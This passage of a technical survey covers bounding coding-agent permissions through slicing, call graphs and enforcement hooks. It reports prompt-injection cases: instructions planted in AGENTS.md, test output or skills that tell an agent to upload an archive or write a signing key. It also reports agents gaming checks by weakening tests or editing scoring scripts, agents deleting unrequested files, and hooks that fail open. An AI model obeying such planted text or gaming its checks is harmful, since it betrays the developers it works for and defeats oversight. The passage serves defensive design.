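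Slices also tend to be scattered. Weiser sliced 19 student-written compilers, each with 500 to 900 executable statements, and merged slices that were nearly the same. Unbroken runs of statements in the resulting slices averaged 11.8 statements. A harness that grants access by file can't limit access to those runs, so slicing helps only when it excludes a whole file, as it does with `ops/audit.py`.

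People sometimes produce much smaller slices by hand. For the benchmark in *SLICEMATE* (Chang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), annotators sliced 200 real Python and Java programs, starting from an assertion in a failing test. The programs averaged 2,106 statements, and the slices contained about 112, or 5%. The difference from the 2007 study suggests that many automatic slices contain code a developer would consider irrelevant. It doesn't establish that a better tool could safely remove that code, because the two studies used different programs and slicing criteria, and a person may dismiss a dependence that a sound analysis has to keep.

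### Why a slice suits reading better than editing

A slice describes the program as it was before the repair. Because Weiser's definition only allows deleting statements from the program, a slice can't contain anything the repair will add, including a new dependence on code the slice left out.

Suppose the correct repair must spread a leftover cent across the invoice lines. The new code needs the number of lines, so `t` now depends on `n`, which the old code used only for the audit. An agent that had seen only the slice might harmlessly count the lines again. But it might also name a new variable `n`, perhaps for the number of decimal places. If it set this variable between lines 2 and 5, `audit` would record the wrong number. `test_total` could still pass, since the amount would be correct.

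An agent that edits a function should therefore be able to read all of it. A forward slice from the changed line helps find other code at risk, but a slice computed before the edit has the same limitation. In the original function, a change to `n` affects only line 5, but after the repair it would also affect the invoice amount.

Slices already help agents read code. *ARISE* (Seddik, Seddik and colleagues, 2026) gave a repair agent a tool that lists the statements in a function that define or use a chosen variable. With this tool and others for searching the repository, the agent solved 22.0% of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, compared with 17.3% without them. Its first guess named a function that needed changing in 60% of issues, up from 43%. Current models may gain less, because they are far stronger than the one tested, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

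The slices in ARISE would be too incomplete to serve as a permission boundary. They stop at the edge of the function and follow data dependences but not control dependences. If both branches of an `if` set a variable, the tool connects a later use only to the assignment that comes last in the source. The agent could find what a slice missed by opening the file, because Seddik and colleagues left its ordinary tools in place.

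### Static and dynamic slices

All the slices so far are static, meaning a tool computes them without running the program and tries to cover every input. A dynamic slice covers one execution. *Dynamic Program Slicing* (Korel and Laski, 1988) defines it as an executable part of the program that produces the same computations for selected variables and inputs. The paper lists more precise handling of arrays and dynamic data structures as an advantage, since the tool can observe which element a statement used.

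A dynamic slice of `total` also includes the plugin used in the run, whereas the static slice, like the closure, contains neither plugin. If a developer runs `total` with the seasonal scheme and slices on `t`, the slice includes `apply` in `plugins/seasonal.py`, and the set grows to six functions in five files. A run with the loyalty scheme instead adds the loyalty plugin's `apply` and `load_customer`, for seven functions in six files.

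Each run omits the plugin that the other run used. A boundary based on the seasonal run would deny the agent access to the loyalty plugin, even if the rounding error occurred there too. Combining slices from many runs reduces this risk but still misses any case that nobody ran. Dynamic slices are therefore better suited to adding functions that the static analysis missed than to removing functions that it found.

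### Slices from a language model

Language models can now compute slices without a dependence graph. SliceMate, built by Chang and colleagues, gives GPT-4o the function that contains the criterion and prompts it for a slice. A parser extracts the calls in that slice, the model identifies the project functions they refer to, and the system adds those functions' code to the input. This process repeats until the system finds no further calls. The model then checks the slice for irrelevant and missing statements and repairs it, in up to five rounds.

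The results below are for SliceMate and some of its competitors on the 200 larger programs. Precision is the share of statements in the tool's slice that belong there, and recall is the share of the correct slice's statements that the tool found.

| Tool | Method | Language | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joern | dependence graph | Python | 0.199 | 0.193 |
| NS-Slicer Pro | trained classifier | Python | 0.172 | 0.793 |
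| SliceMate | language model agents | Python | 0.931 | 0.689 |
| TypeSlicer | dependence graph | Java | 0.734 | 0.398 |
| NS-Slicer Pro | trained classifier | Java | 0.319 | 0.917 |
| SliceMate | language model agents | Java | 0.896 | 0.675 |

SliceMate rarely includes an irrelevant statement, but it misses almost a third of the relevant ones. Its slices exactly matched the annotators' for only 2% of the Python programs and 6% of the Java programs. The graph-based tools' poor results show that a theoretically sound method can still miss many dependences in practice, particularly between files.

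Chang and colleagues also found that SliceMate's slices included every known faulty statement for 71% of the Python bugs and 84% of the Java bugs. For the remaining bugs, an agent confined to these slices could not have seen all of the faulty code. Granting access by file would recover some of it, because a whole file becomes accessible if the slice includes any statement from it. Models newer than GPT-4o may also miss less.

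Models can also invent statements. *SLICEFORMER* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows outputs with variable names and expressions that don't exist in the source, and prevents some of these errors by restricting the model to words from the input. For a boundary, invented statements are a minor problem because the harness can discard any line that isn't in the repository, but it has no comparable check for missing lines.

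*TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model only to remove code from a set that an ordinary analysis has already found. It aims to describe agents' tools accurately, so that an attacker can't mislead an agent with a false description. TrustDesc builds a call graph from the tool's entry function and shows a model each function together with the places that call it. The model removes branches that those calls can never reach, and sometimes whole functions. In one spreadsheet tool, for instance, a function accepts an optional chart style, but no caller supplies one, so the model removes the code for custom grid lines.

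With the resulting descriptions, an agent completed an average of 87.7% of 208 tasks involving 52 tools, compared with 84.1% with the original descriptions. This is good evidence that the descriptions are useful, but little evidence of how often the model removed code that could run, since a description can still be useful without a minor branch. A permission boundary that omits such a branch may fail if the repair concerns it.

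Pruning with a model would make a boundary smaller in cases where a cautious analysis can't. A model could classify `audit` as an ordinary logging call and leave it out, while a tool following Weiser's worst-case rule would have to keep it. But the pruned boundary would no longer be sound, even if the original graph was, and the same repository might produce different boundaries on different runs.

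The boundary would also become less independent of text in the repository. A comment claiming that a function is obsolete could persuade the model to remove it. TrustDesc deletes comments and docstrings, but only after the pruning. If the model can only remove functions, the possible damage is limited because it can't grant access to anything outside the original graph. A model that builds the slice itself, as in SliceMate, has no such limit. It is safer to let the model's slice determine what the agent reads first and the full computed set determine what it is allowed to read.

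### "Slices" of a user's request

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, use the word "slice" for something different. Their system, PAuth, controls the calls that an agent makes to online services such as banks. Each service translates the user's request into an "NL (natural-language) slice", a formula for the call it should receive. If a user asks to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from a Chase account, Chase's slice is a transfer to Citi of a quarter of that balance. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 but stops one of $101 and asks the user. Signed records show where each value came from, so the agent can't invent the balance.

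In tests, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 calls that deviated from the user's request. It doesn't analyse a repository or find dependences between statements. It works because the request almost completely determines the correct call. But a request to fix the rounding in invoice totals doesn't determine which lines to change, so a harness would have no expected edit to compare with the agent's.

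## Turning the computed set into read, edit and run permissions

The callee closure of `total` and its two direct callers lie in seven files. A permission boundary must also specify which of these files the agent may edit, which it may only read, and what it may run. The call graph determines some of these permissions, but the rest depend on the user's request and on project conventions that no call graph records.

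### Why a relevant file may not be editable

The agent needs to read `api/routes.py` because `post_invoice` relies on the amount that `total` returns, but it has no reason to change the file. If the agent rounded the amount in `post_invoice`, the web response would look right, but `total` would still return the wrong amount to every other caller.

*Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (Eun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a file's informational relevance, which is whether it helps the agent understand or plan the work, from its operational role, which is what the agent may or must do with it. For instance, an agent may have to read a controller, the code that receives a web request, to understand a route that must not change. It may also have to change a regression test that is not mentioned in the maintenance request.

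The files most important to a task are sometimes those that most need protection. *FML-bench* (2026) tests agents that try to improve machine-learning code. Each task lists the files an agent may change, and the harness protects everything else, including the scripts that score the result. An agent that could edit those scripts could raise its score without improving the code.

Permission to edit a file should also be separate from permission to create or delete one. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen et al., 2026) measured these actions separately in tasks from 115 repositories. When Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.5, had to write a missing function, it created an unrequested file in 4.7% of runs, changed an unrelated file in 1%, and never deleted one. When OpenHands, running GPT-5, had to delete a file or move a function to another file, it changed an unrelated file in 2% of runs but deleted something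 it shouldn't have in 16.5%. The agents and tasks both differ, so these figures don't compare the products fairly, but they do suggest that a single "write" permission covers risks of very different sizes. For the rounding repair, "edit" will mean changing the contents of an existing file.

### Needed files that the closure leaves out

Adding the direct callers of `total` to its callee closure brings in `test_total` but would still miss a test that called `post_invoice`, which is two steps away from `total`.

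Tests often need editing as well as reading. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) studied 114,134 merged pull requests (proposed changes that a project accepted) in 391 Java repositories. Test code changed in 60.1% of those with traces of a coding agent and in 59.4% of the others. A harness that made all tests read-only would therefore have blocked part of about 60% of these pull requests. The share may be lower for bug fixes alone. An older study by Levin and Yehudai, cited in the paper, found that in half of 61 Java projects, fewer than a quarter of bug-fixing commits changed tests.

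An agent with edit access to a test can make the test pass by weakening it. One compromise is to let the agent add tests freely but have a person review any change to an existing one. This rule would interrupt agents less often than it would interrupt developers. Milanese and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size within the same repository and found that those with agent involvement added tests more often and modified or deleted them less often.

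Many other needed files contain no functions. In the 105 issues that Fattha and colleagues studied, the fixes touched 727 files, of which 403 were tests, changelogs, or build and development files. The fixes created 185 of the 727 files, and only 10 of those were source files. The best method predicted the exact path of 30% of the new source files and 2% of the other new files. A boundary that lists individual paths will therefore omit most new files, so the harness has to allow file creation by directory. How much this matters depends on the project. Ansible accounts for 57 of the 105 issues but 166 of the 185 new files.

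Configuration and schemas can affect a function without appearing in the call graph. The invoice repository keeps its tax rates in Python code. If it kept them in a settings file instead, `rate_for` would open that file at run time, but the call graph would have no edge to it. Similarly, a database schema that stores amounts with two decimal places could cause a rounding error, and the call graph would not include the schema.

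Generated code needs different permissions from ordinary code. If a generator builds a file from a schema, any edit to that file is lost the next time the generator runs. The agent should therefore be able to read the generated file, edit the schema and run the generator.

### Assigning permissions in the invoice repository

A harness could assign permissions for the rounding repair in six steps:

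1. Give the agent no access to any file.
2. Allow it to read every file that contains a function in the callee closure or a direct caller of the target. Add any files that a project rule names for this kind of task.
3. Allow it to edit the file that contains the target and the tests that call the target.
4. Allow it to request edit access to any other file that contains a function in the slice on the wrong value.
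5. Allow it to run only the commands that test the target.
6. Apply the project's own prohibitions last, so that they override the earlier steps.

With no special project rules, the result is as follows:

| File | Access | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `billing/invoice.py` | read, edit | contains `total` |
| `tests/test_invoice.py` | read, edit, run | checks `total`, and may assert the old amount |
| `billing/tax.py` | read, edit on request | `apply_tax` may cause the rounding error |
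| `billing/rates.py` | read, edit on request | `rate_for` may return too few digits |
| `billing/discount.py` | read, edit on request | `get_discount` selects the discount |
| `ops/audit.py` | read | `total` calls it, but it doesn't affect the amount |
| `api/routes.py` | read | relies on the result of `total` |
| `plugins/loyalty.py` | none | no edge leads to it |
| `plugins/seasonal.py` | none | no edge leads to it |
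| `store/customers.py` | none | only the loyalty plugin and the export call it |
| `admin/export.py` | none | unrelated to invoice totals |

The agent can initially read seven files, edit two and run the tests in one. It has no access to the other four.

The category "edit on request" resembles an arrangement in *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026). In its main example, an agent has to pass a timeout setting from one file to another. The agent starts with access to the first file, its test and the test command. A written contract lets it request access to the second file, with separate permissions for reading and writing, but it has no access to an unrelated note on packaging. Santos-Grueiro takes the contract as given, but a closure and a slice could supply a first draft of it.

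The agent has to ask before editing the other three files in the slice because `apply_tax` and `rate_for` could have many other callers in a larger repository, and an unnecessary edit to either would affect them all. If the fault is in one of those files, asking adds one interruption. Granting edit access to the whole slice at once would be simpler, but would raise the number of editable files from two to five. That may be the better choice if nobody is available to answer requests.

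Whether to grant read access to `ops/audit.py` is also a judgement call. The slice excludes the file, and a harness could withhold it if it contained anything confidential. If it contains nothing confidential, there is a reason to grant access, since reading the file helps the agent avoid changing what `audit` records.

Sensible rules can't correct a faulty graph. In the plugin example, the rounding error might be in the seasonal discount, but step 2 is never applied to that file.

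### The Boundary Contracts pilot

Eun and colleagues tested whether stating such roles helps an agent. Their Boundary Contract is a machine-readable file that assigns roles to the files involved in one task. It has four roles:

- **Editable:** the agent may change the file.
- **Inspect-only:** the agent may use the file as evidence but should leave it unchanged.
- **Required:** the file, or a file of that type, should form part of the finished work.
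- **Protected:** the agent should not change the file for this request.

Ordinary permission systems have no equivalent of "required", because it expresses an obligation. In the invoice repository, it could oblige the agent to include a test with a rounding repair.

The pilot used a company's information system with more than 2,900 Java and XML artifacts. The 40 tasks covered eight common kinds of maintenance, such as adding a field to a response or changing a validation rule, with five tasks of each kind. A Codex-based agent did each task twice, once with only the request and once with the request and a contract, and could search the whole repository both times.

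The contracts came from a knowledge base, not a static dependency closure. Eun and colleagues built the knowledge base before the tasks began, and it recorded which files usually change together, common types of change, and maintenance rules. For each request, a separate agent retrieved the likely groups of files and types of change and drafted a contract from them. The agent did not see the evaluation records, which listed the expected edits and behaviour.

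The table shows the results for all 40 tasks, and for the 21 in which both runs changed at least one file in common. Selection F1, averaged over the tasks, compares the files the agent changed with those it should have changed.

| Measure | 40 tasks, request only | 40 tasks, with contract | 21 tasks, request only | 21 tasks, with contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection F1 | 0.440 | 0.682 | 0.652 | 0.786 |
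| Extra edits | 56 | 22 | 29 | 9 |
| Required behaviour covered | 42.9% | 67.3% | 67.3% | 75.0% |
| Blocking defects | 52 | 26 | 19 | 11 |
| Strictly acceptable patches | 9 | 18 | 7 | 11 |

A patch counted as strictly acceptable if it had all the required behaviour and test evidence, no blocking defect, and no sign that it would break something else. With a contract, the agent also omitted fewer expected edits across the 40 tasks (34, compared with 62 without one) and met the test requirements in more tasks (26, compared with 11).

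The 21-task comparison tests whether a contract, which names likely files, helps only by showing the agent where to look. If so, its benefit should shrink once both runs have found the right area. Extra edits still fell by more than two-thirds in this subset, which suggests that the roles also restrained the agent after it had found a relevant file. But a run that shares one file with another may still lack the rest, which the contract could have supplied. The other 19 tasks also account for five of the nine additional acceptable patches, as expected if finding the right files was a large part of the benefit. Eun and colleagues propose a cleaner test in which both runs receive the same files and only the roles differ.

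The pilot also ran each condition only once, so it is unclear how much the results vary by chance. Reviewers judged the patches against fixed criteria, starting from a model's draft assessment, but nobody ran the repository's full test suite. The pilot didn't test the roles separately, so the improvement in test evidence may come largely from the "required" role, which reminds the agent to write a test without restricting anything.

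The contracts were advisory text given to the agent, and no tool rejected edits to protected files. The pilot is therefore stronger evidence for telling an agent about roles than for enforcing them. Some runs failed because the contract was too narrow, and enforcement would have made such errors harder to overcome. The pilot also does not show that a boundary from a call graph would work as well, because a call graph does not contain the project's maintenance rules or its history of files changing together.

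### Permissions that require other permissions

Running `tests/test_invoice.py` requires permission to run Python and pytest and to load the modules the test uses. The closure of `test_total` contains seven functions in six files, and the test process has to load all six files. It may also write cache files, which Do and colleagues had to exclude when they counted unrequested changes.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, give a general method for finding such requirements. Let *X* be the permissions someone has chosen, and let *D* contain a pair (*a*, *b*) whenever permission *a* requires permission *b*. The method starts with *X* and repeatedly adds what its members require:

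```
X_0     = X
X_(i+1) = X_i together with every b such that
          a is in X_i and (a, b) is in D
```

It stops when a step adds nothing. Write cl(*X*) for the result. Provided that *D* stays fixed and only finitely many permissions are reachable, Shi and colleagues prove two facts:

- A worklist algorithm terminates and returns the unique smallest set that contains *X* and everything its members require.
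- cl(*X* ∪ *Y*) = cl(*X*) ∪ cl(*Y*) for any two sets of permissions *X* and *Y*.

The first follows from the same argument as for the closure of `total`, with permissions in place of functions. The second holds because every chain of requirements that starts in the combined set starts in either *X* or *Y*.

When a harness withdraws a permission, it should recompute the closure from the permissions that remain, because they may share dependencies with the withdrawn one. Suppose the agent may run both the invoice test and a code formatter written in Python. If the harness withdraws the formatter and everything it required, the agent also loses access to the Python interpreter, and the test stops working. Recomputing the closure keeps the interpreter, because the test still requires it.

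This closure is the smallest for a given *X*, but it doesn't show whether the task needs the formatter.

Run access can also widen read access. If the agent can edit `total` and run its test, it can make `total` open `admin/export.py` and print the contents. The agent can read anything the test process can read, even files that its own file-reading tool isn't permitted to open. The test process should therefore have only the access the test requires.

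### Removing one permission and running the task again

Shi and colleagues developed Aletheia to check repository rule files, such as `AGENTS.md`, which contain project instructions for coding agents. An attacker can plant a request for unnecessary access in such a file. In their example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function, but the rule file contains an instruction to upload an archive to an outside server first. The upload needs permission to read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the server.

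A language model extracts these permissions from the rule file. Aletheia then runs the task once with all of them and once more for each permission, with only that one removed. Each run starts from the original project and receives the same instructions, including the malicious one. Aletheia classifies a permission as unnecessary for the task if three conditions hold:

- the result of the full run passes the tests;
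- the result of the restricted run passes the same tests;
- the restricted run really had less access.

The last condition rules out comparisons in which removing a permission has no effect. If a rule file lists read permissions for both an archive and the folder that contains it, the agent can still read the archive after the first permission is removed. A pass would then not show whether the task needs the archive.

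Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious rule files in its evaluation and 3 of 85 harmless ones. Testing a harmless file took an average of 44.35 seconds and cost about $0.22. These results are strong, but the case was easy, since every test used GPT-5.5 and the same task, renaming one function. That task doesn't require uploading files or reading credentials, so removing those permissions should rarely affect the result. The basic access that every run kept probably also reduced false alarms. If a harmless rule requested a tool the agent already had, removing the request changed nothing and couldn't trigger a flag.

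The same method could test a boundary computed from code. The invoice boundary starts with ten permissions (seven to read, two to edit and one to run), so the test would take 11 runs. The first run might already complete the repair, which makes the method more useful for checking the assignment rules on past tasks than for setting permissions during new ones.

The method's results would also depend on the tests. If the harness withheld `api/routes.py`, the agent could still repair `total` and pass `test_total`, so the method would classify the file as unnecessary even if the repair broke `post_invoice`, which no test covers. A failed run would not prove that the file was necessary either, because the agent may have failed for reasons unrelated to the missing permission.

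*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a related test to skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and scripts for agents. It removes or neutralises an action in the skill and replays the task, whereas Aletheia leaves the instructions unchanged and removes the permission. *SkillScope* also checks whether the user's request authorises the action. An action counts as over-privileged if it is unauthorised or unnecessary, so the same upload may be acceptable for one request and excessive for another.

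### Why there may be no single smallest set

Removing permissions one at a time doesn't always lead to a smallest set. Shi and colleagues give the example of an agent with two editing tools, either of which can rename the function. The agent can lose either tool, but it needs to keep one of them.

The rounding repair could have the same structure. Suppose a developer could correct the amount in either `total` or `apply_tax`. Edit access to either `billing/invoice.py` or `billing/tax.py` would then be enough. Neither permission contains the other, and an agent with neither permission couldn't make the repair. The task therefore has two minimal sufficient sets and no single smallest one.

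Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, measured how often this happens with permissions for online services. Microsoft and Google publish tables showing which operations each permission allows. Xu treated a task as a fixed set of operations *T*. A grant, meaning a set of permissions, is sufficient if it allows every operation in *T*. One grant is smaller than another if it allows only some of the operations the other allows. Two grants are incomparable if each allows something the other doesn't.

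Xu found two or more incomparable minimal grants for 29.8% to 33.3% of the tasks on Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's interface to its cloud services, and for 3.2% of the Google tasks. One Google task is to read information about a project in BigQuery, a database service. The `bigquery` permission allows 286 operations, 144 of which change something. The read-only permission for the whole cloud platform allows 565 operations, 61 of which change something. The `bigquery` permission allows fewer operations overall but more that change something, and there is no reason in the task to prefer either permission.

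These percentages don't apply to files. Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables instead of observing what agents do. More importantly, the minimal grants differ because each permission bundles many operations, and the bundles overlap. A harness that can grant each kind of access to each file separately doesn't have this problem. If a task requires a fixed list of file accesses, the smallest sufficient set is that list plus whatever those accesses require.

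If access is granted by folder and the folders form an ordinary tree, there is always a smallest folder containing a given file, because any two folders that contain it must be nested. With overlapping groups, there can be more than one minimal choice. Suppose `billing/tax.py` belongs to both a "billing" group and a "tax rules" group, and each contains files the other lacks. Granting either group would be sufficient, but neither is a subset of the other.

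For files, the more important cause is that an agent can often complete a task in several ways. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, define what a task needs as a family of sets, each sufficient for at least one plan that completes it, and conclude that this family need not have a unique minimum. Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, study files directly, asking models to infer which ones a task needs to read, write and execute. According to Xu, their paper also notes that the right boundary may not be unique, because different agents take different routes. Zhang and Zhang don't estimate how often this happens, and Xu's figures can't be used to estimate it because they hold the route fixed.

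A harness therefore needs a rule for choosing between minimal permission sets. Leaving the choice to a model is risky even if it avoids obviously excessive permissions. When Xu offered six leading models a mixture of minimal and larger sets, they chose a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of the decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk and better on at least one.

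Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. For the rounding repair, the harness could ask the user whether the agent should edit `billing/invoice.py` or `billing/tax.py`. The six-step procedure fixes this choice in advance by starting with the target's file. This makes the choice predictable, but a developer might make the repair in a different file.

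## Enforcing the boundary on the agent's tool calls

A harness can enforce the invoice boundary at five points, from the prompt to the finished change. Only some of these points allow it to distinguish `total` from `line_sum`, which are in the same file, and what happens when enforcement fails also depends on the point.

| Enforcement point | Sees files? | Sees functions? | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
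| Instructions in the prompt | can name them | can name them | the agent goes ahead |
| Check before a tool call | yes for file tools, often not for shell commands | only if it parses the edit | depends on the product: the call proceeds or stops |
| Edit tool for named functions | yes | yes | the file stays as it was |
| Operating-system sandbox | yes | no | commands outside the sandbox escape its limits |
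| Check of the finished change | yes, if they changed | only if it parses the change | the change goes through unchecked |

### Instructions in the prompt

A prompt can express any boundary, including "edit `total` but not `line_sum`" or "read this file only to understand the caller". The Boundary Contracts pilot set its boundaries this way. In *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, Roy (2026) calls an instruction file "a soft contract" because it can state a rule but can't enforce it. If the agent breaks the rule, the harness still carries out the edit, and nobody finds out unless they read the change. Instructions are still useful alongside enforcement, since an agent told its limits will probably make fewer calls that the harness has to refuse.

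### Checks before a tool call

The harness receives every tool call before it runs, so it can check the call against the boundary. Claude Code lets users add their own check as a hook, a program that runs before each call. The hook receives the tool's name and input and can allow the call, deny it or ask the user. For example, if the agent tries to edit `billing/tax.py`, the hook can look up the path, find that it is marked "edit on request" and ask the user.

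A broken hook usually provides no protection. According to Anthropic, a hook that reports its decision by exit code blocks a call only with code 2. If the hook crashes with code 1, the usual code for an error, Claude Code shows a notice and runs the call anyway. It also runs the call if the hook is a web service that times out or can't be reached. This is called failing open. To fail closed, which means refusing the call when the check breaks, a boundary hook for Claude Code should catch its own errors and exit with code 2.

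Shell commands are harder to check because the hook receives only their text. Anthropic warns that a rule forbidding a command "isn't a security boundary around the program", since the same program can run in a form that the rule doesn't match. Roy's list of forbidden commands protected only two paths, but it grew from 14 rules to 586 over five weeks of revisions.

The rules also interfered with ordinary work. The harness refused 64 commands over seven weeks, and 54 of them were chains that it refused in full because only one part had triggered a rule. With a short list of permitted commands, such as the one that runs `tests/test_invoice.py`, whoever writes the rules at least doesn't have to foresee every command that should be forbidden.

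### Separate permissions for each agent

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, a check of this kind meant to limit the damage from planted instructions. Before an agent reads any file, a separate model call uses only the user's request and the names of the project's files to predict which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code validates the prediction and freezes it as the upper limit for the task, so nothing the agents read later can raise it.

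An orchestrating agent then divides the work among other agents, each with its own list of permissions. The harness stores these lists where the models can't change them. Read and write permissions cover a file or folder, and a run permission covers any command that starts with a given prefix, such as `pytest`. If a line chains several commands, the harness checks each one. CapScope has no permissions for individual functions.

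In the paper's main example, one agent runs the failing tests of a login module and another edits the source. The test output contains a planted instruction to put a new signing key in `src/auth/keys.py`. A list of dangerous paths would probably not include this ordinary source file, and the task as a whole requires edits in `src`. CapScope blocks the edit because the agent that read the instruction has no write permission.

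Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug. They planted an instruction to run a project script or write a project file, either of which would leave a mark that no normal repair would. The instruction appeared in one of five places: the README, the `AGENTS.md` instruction file, a skill, a source comment or the test output. They ran every combination three times under each of four sets of rules. All 300 runs used the same division of work and the same model, Qwen3.5-flash.

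| Rules | Planted action carried out | Bug repaired | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| One fixed policy for every task | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

Under CapScope, the model still attempted the planted action in 34 of the 75 runs, so most of the protection came from the harness. All three actions that got through were planted in `AGENTS.md`. Bouras and colleagues attribute such cases to permissions that were wider than the subtask needed, or that the orchestrator chose because the planted text influenced it.

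Only two of CapScope's seven failed repairs were due to overly narrow permissions. In both, the initial prediction left out a write that the repair needed. In two others, the testing agent proposed the right edit, but the workflow didn't pass it to the agent that could make it. The remaining three runs had passing tests but hit the time limit.

The gap between the last two rows of the table matters for dependency analysis because a boundary computed for the rounding repair and given to a single agent resembles the shared policy. A planted instruction can use any permission the repair needs. Dependency analysis might produce a tighter boundary than a model's guess from file names, but the agent would still be able to edit `total`. CapScope's results suggest giving one agent permission to run `test_total` and another permission to edit `total`. However, CapScope more than doubled the mean running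 time, partly because agents kept repeating refused calls. The figures come from one small model and five small repairs, so the size of the benefit may differ for other models and repairs.

CapScope doesn't control what an allowed command does once it starts. `pytest` imports the project's modules, so an agent allowed to run the tests can also run any code in those modules. Bouras and colleagues therefore recommend running the process in a sandbox as well. The results cover unwanted actions but not disclosure, because agents could read the whole repository under all four sets of rules.

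### Tools that consult a dependency graph before an edit

CapScope doesn't analyse code dependencies. Several developer tools do, but most only make the agent look at the dependencies before it edits.

Ctxo's *Safe-Edit Guard* is meant to stop agents from changing a function without checking what calls it. Before Claude Code edits a high-impact function, a hook checks whether the agent has looked up the function's dependents during the session. If it hasn't, the hook blocks the edit and shows the agent which lookup to run. Once the agent has run the lookup, the hook allows the edit regardless of the result.

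By default, a function counts as high-impact if it has at least three dependents and ranks in the top 15% for centrality in the import graph. `total` has only two dependents, so the agent could edit it without a lookup. An edit also proceeds if the guard's process crashes or times out. Ctxo provides only written guidance in products other than Claude Code.

Eilodon's *CALM* has its own edit tool, which blocks changes to a heavily used or high-risk function until the agent meets three conditions. The agent must have requested information about that function, including its callers, during the session. It must also set `confirm` to true and give a reason that cites a real caller. The agent can meet all three conditions without a person's approval, so CALM doesn't forbid these edits.

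CALM's gate depends on an accurate call graph, because a function with many missed callers may not count as heavily used. In a test on Rust code, about 80% of the calls found by CALM's basic analysis were correct, but it found only 19% of the calls in a compiler-based index. Eilodon has since added compiler data to the graph, which should reduce the number of missed calls, but hasn't repeated the test.

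The source code of codelens-mcp, another code-analysis server, contains a stricter gate. In its `refactor-full` profile, the server refuses an edit if no recent check covered the target file, or if the check reported a blocker that the agent hasn't resolved. The gate is off in the other profiles.

CodeClone forbids some edits, but the agent chooses the limit. In CodeClone's *Your first governed edit*, the agent first declares which files it intends to change. CodeClone then returns permission to edit and a list of dependents to review, and it counts edits to undeclared files as violations. If the agent needs another file, it can start again with a wider declaration. The dependency graph informs this process but doesn't set the limit. CodeClone's *Atomic change control* lists the protected items as stored baselines, CodeClone's own generated files and explicitly forbidden paths.

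CodeClone's *Cursor Plugin* describes a hook for the Cursor editor that blocks edits and most shell commands when no declaration is active, and that fails closed. By default, it covers only Python files and related shell commands. The hook checks that a declaration exists before an edit, but the comparison with the declared files comes afterward. According to Ctxo, however, Cursor has no hook that can block an edit, so anyone who relies on this one should test it in their own version of Cursor.

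These tools use the graph to warn the agent about a risky edit, but the agent still decides whether to make it. None of them computes a set of functions that the agent may edit.

### Edit tools that address named functions

Most agents edit files as text. They supply a passage to replace, and the tool searches the file for it, so the call doesn't specify which function it will change. *CODESTRUCT* (Kim, Hsu et al., 2026) replaces this method with two tools that work on the syntax tree. `readCode` returns a complete function or class by name. `editCode` takes an operation (insert, replace or remove), the name of a function or class, and any new code. A call might replace `billing/invoice.py::total`.

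`editCode` parses the file, finds the named node and adjusts the new code to the surrounding indentation. It then applies the operation to the tree and writes the file only if the resulting syntax is valid. If the name matches nothing or the new code doesn't parse, the agent receives an error and the file stays unchanged.

Kim and colleagues designed CodeStruct to make editing more reliable, not to control access. On SWE-bench Verified, it raised GPT-5's success rate from 66.0% to 67.2% and Qwen3-Coder's from 61.2% to 66.2%. The much smaller GPT-5-nano improved from 19.6% to 40.4%, mainly because it had often failed to produce any patch with text-based tools. Only Qwen3-8B, the smallest model tested, did worse, and the drop was slight. These results suggest that a harness could require edits by function name without making agents less capable.

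The harness can compare the name in the call with the boundary, so it could accept an edit to `total` and refuse one to `line_sum`. But checking the name is not enough, because the replacement for `total` could include a second function after it, and the syntax check would accept both. The name may also be ambiguous, since `readCode` accepts abbreviations and can return several matches. The harness should work out which definition the name refers to before it checks the permission.

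To limit reading in the same way, the harness would have to turn off some of `readCode`'s other modes, which return whole small files or chosen ranges of lines. CodeStruct also parses each file separately, so it can't tell which functions in other files call `total`. That information would have to come from the call graph.

### Checking which functions an edit changes

A harness can check edits by function even if the agent uses an ordinary text editor. It compares the file before and after the proposed edit:

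1. Apply the edit to a copy of the file and parse both versions. If the new version doesn't parse, refuse the edit.
2. List the functions in each version by their full names. Treat all code outside functions as one more item.
3. Match the items in the two lists by name.
4. Mark an item as changed if its text differs or if it appears in only one version.
5. Refuse the edit if any changed item is outside the edit set, and tell the agent which one.

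Let *B*(*d*) be the text of item *d* before the edit and *A*(*d*) its text afterwards, with a missing item counting as different from any text. The set of changed items is *C* = {*d* : *B*(*d*) ≠ *A*(*d*)}. The harness accepts the edit only if *C* ⊆ *P*, where *P* is the edit set.

Suppose the edit set for the rounding repair contains only `total` and `test_total`. The agent submits an edit to `billing/invoice.py` that rounds the result of `total` with Python's `Decimal` type, and also rounds each amount in `line_sum`:

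| Item | Change | In the edit set? |
|---|---|---|
| code outside functions | adds `from decimal import Decimal` | no |
| `total` | rounds the result | yes |
| `line_sum` | rounds each line | no |

The harness refuses the edit because of `line_sum` and the import. A file-level boundary would have accepted it, since the agent may edit `billing/invoice.py`. Refusing the change to `line_sum` is useful because rounding twice could introduce a new error. If `line_sum` is at fault, the agent can request access to it, as it would for `apply_tax`.

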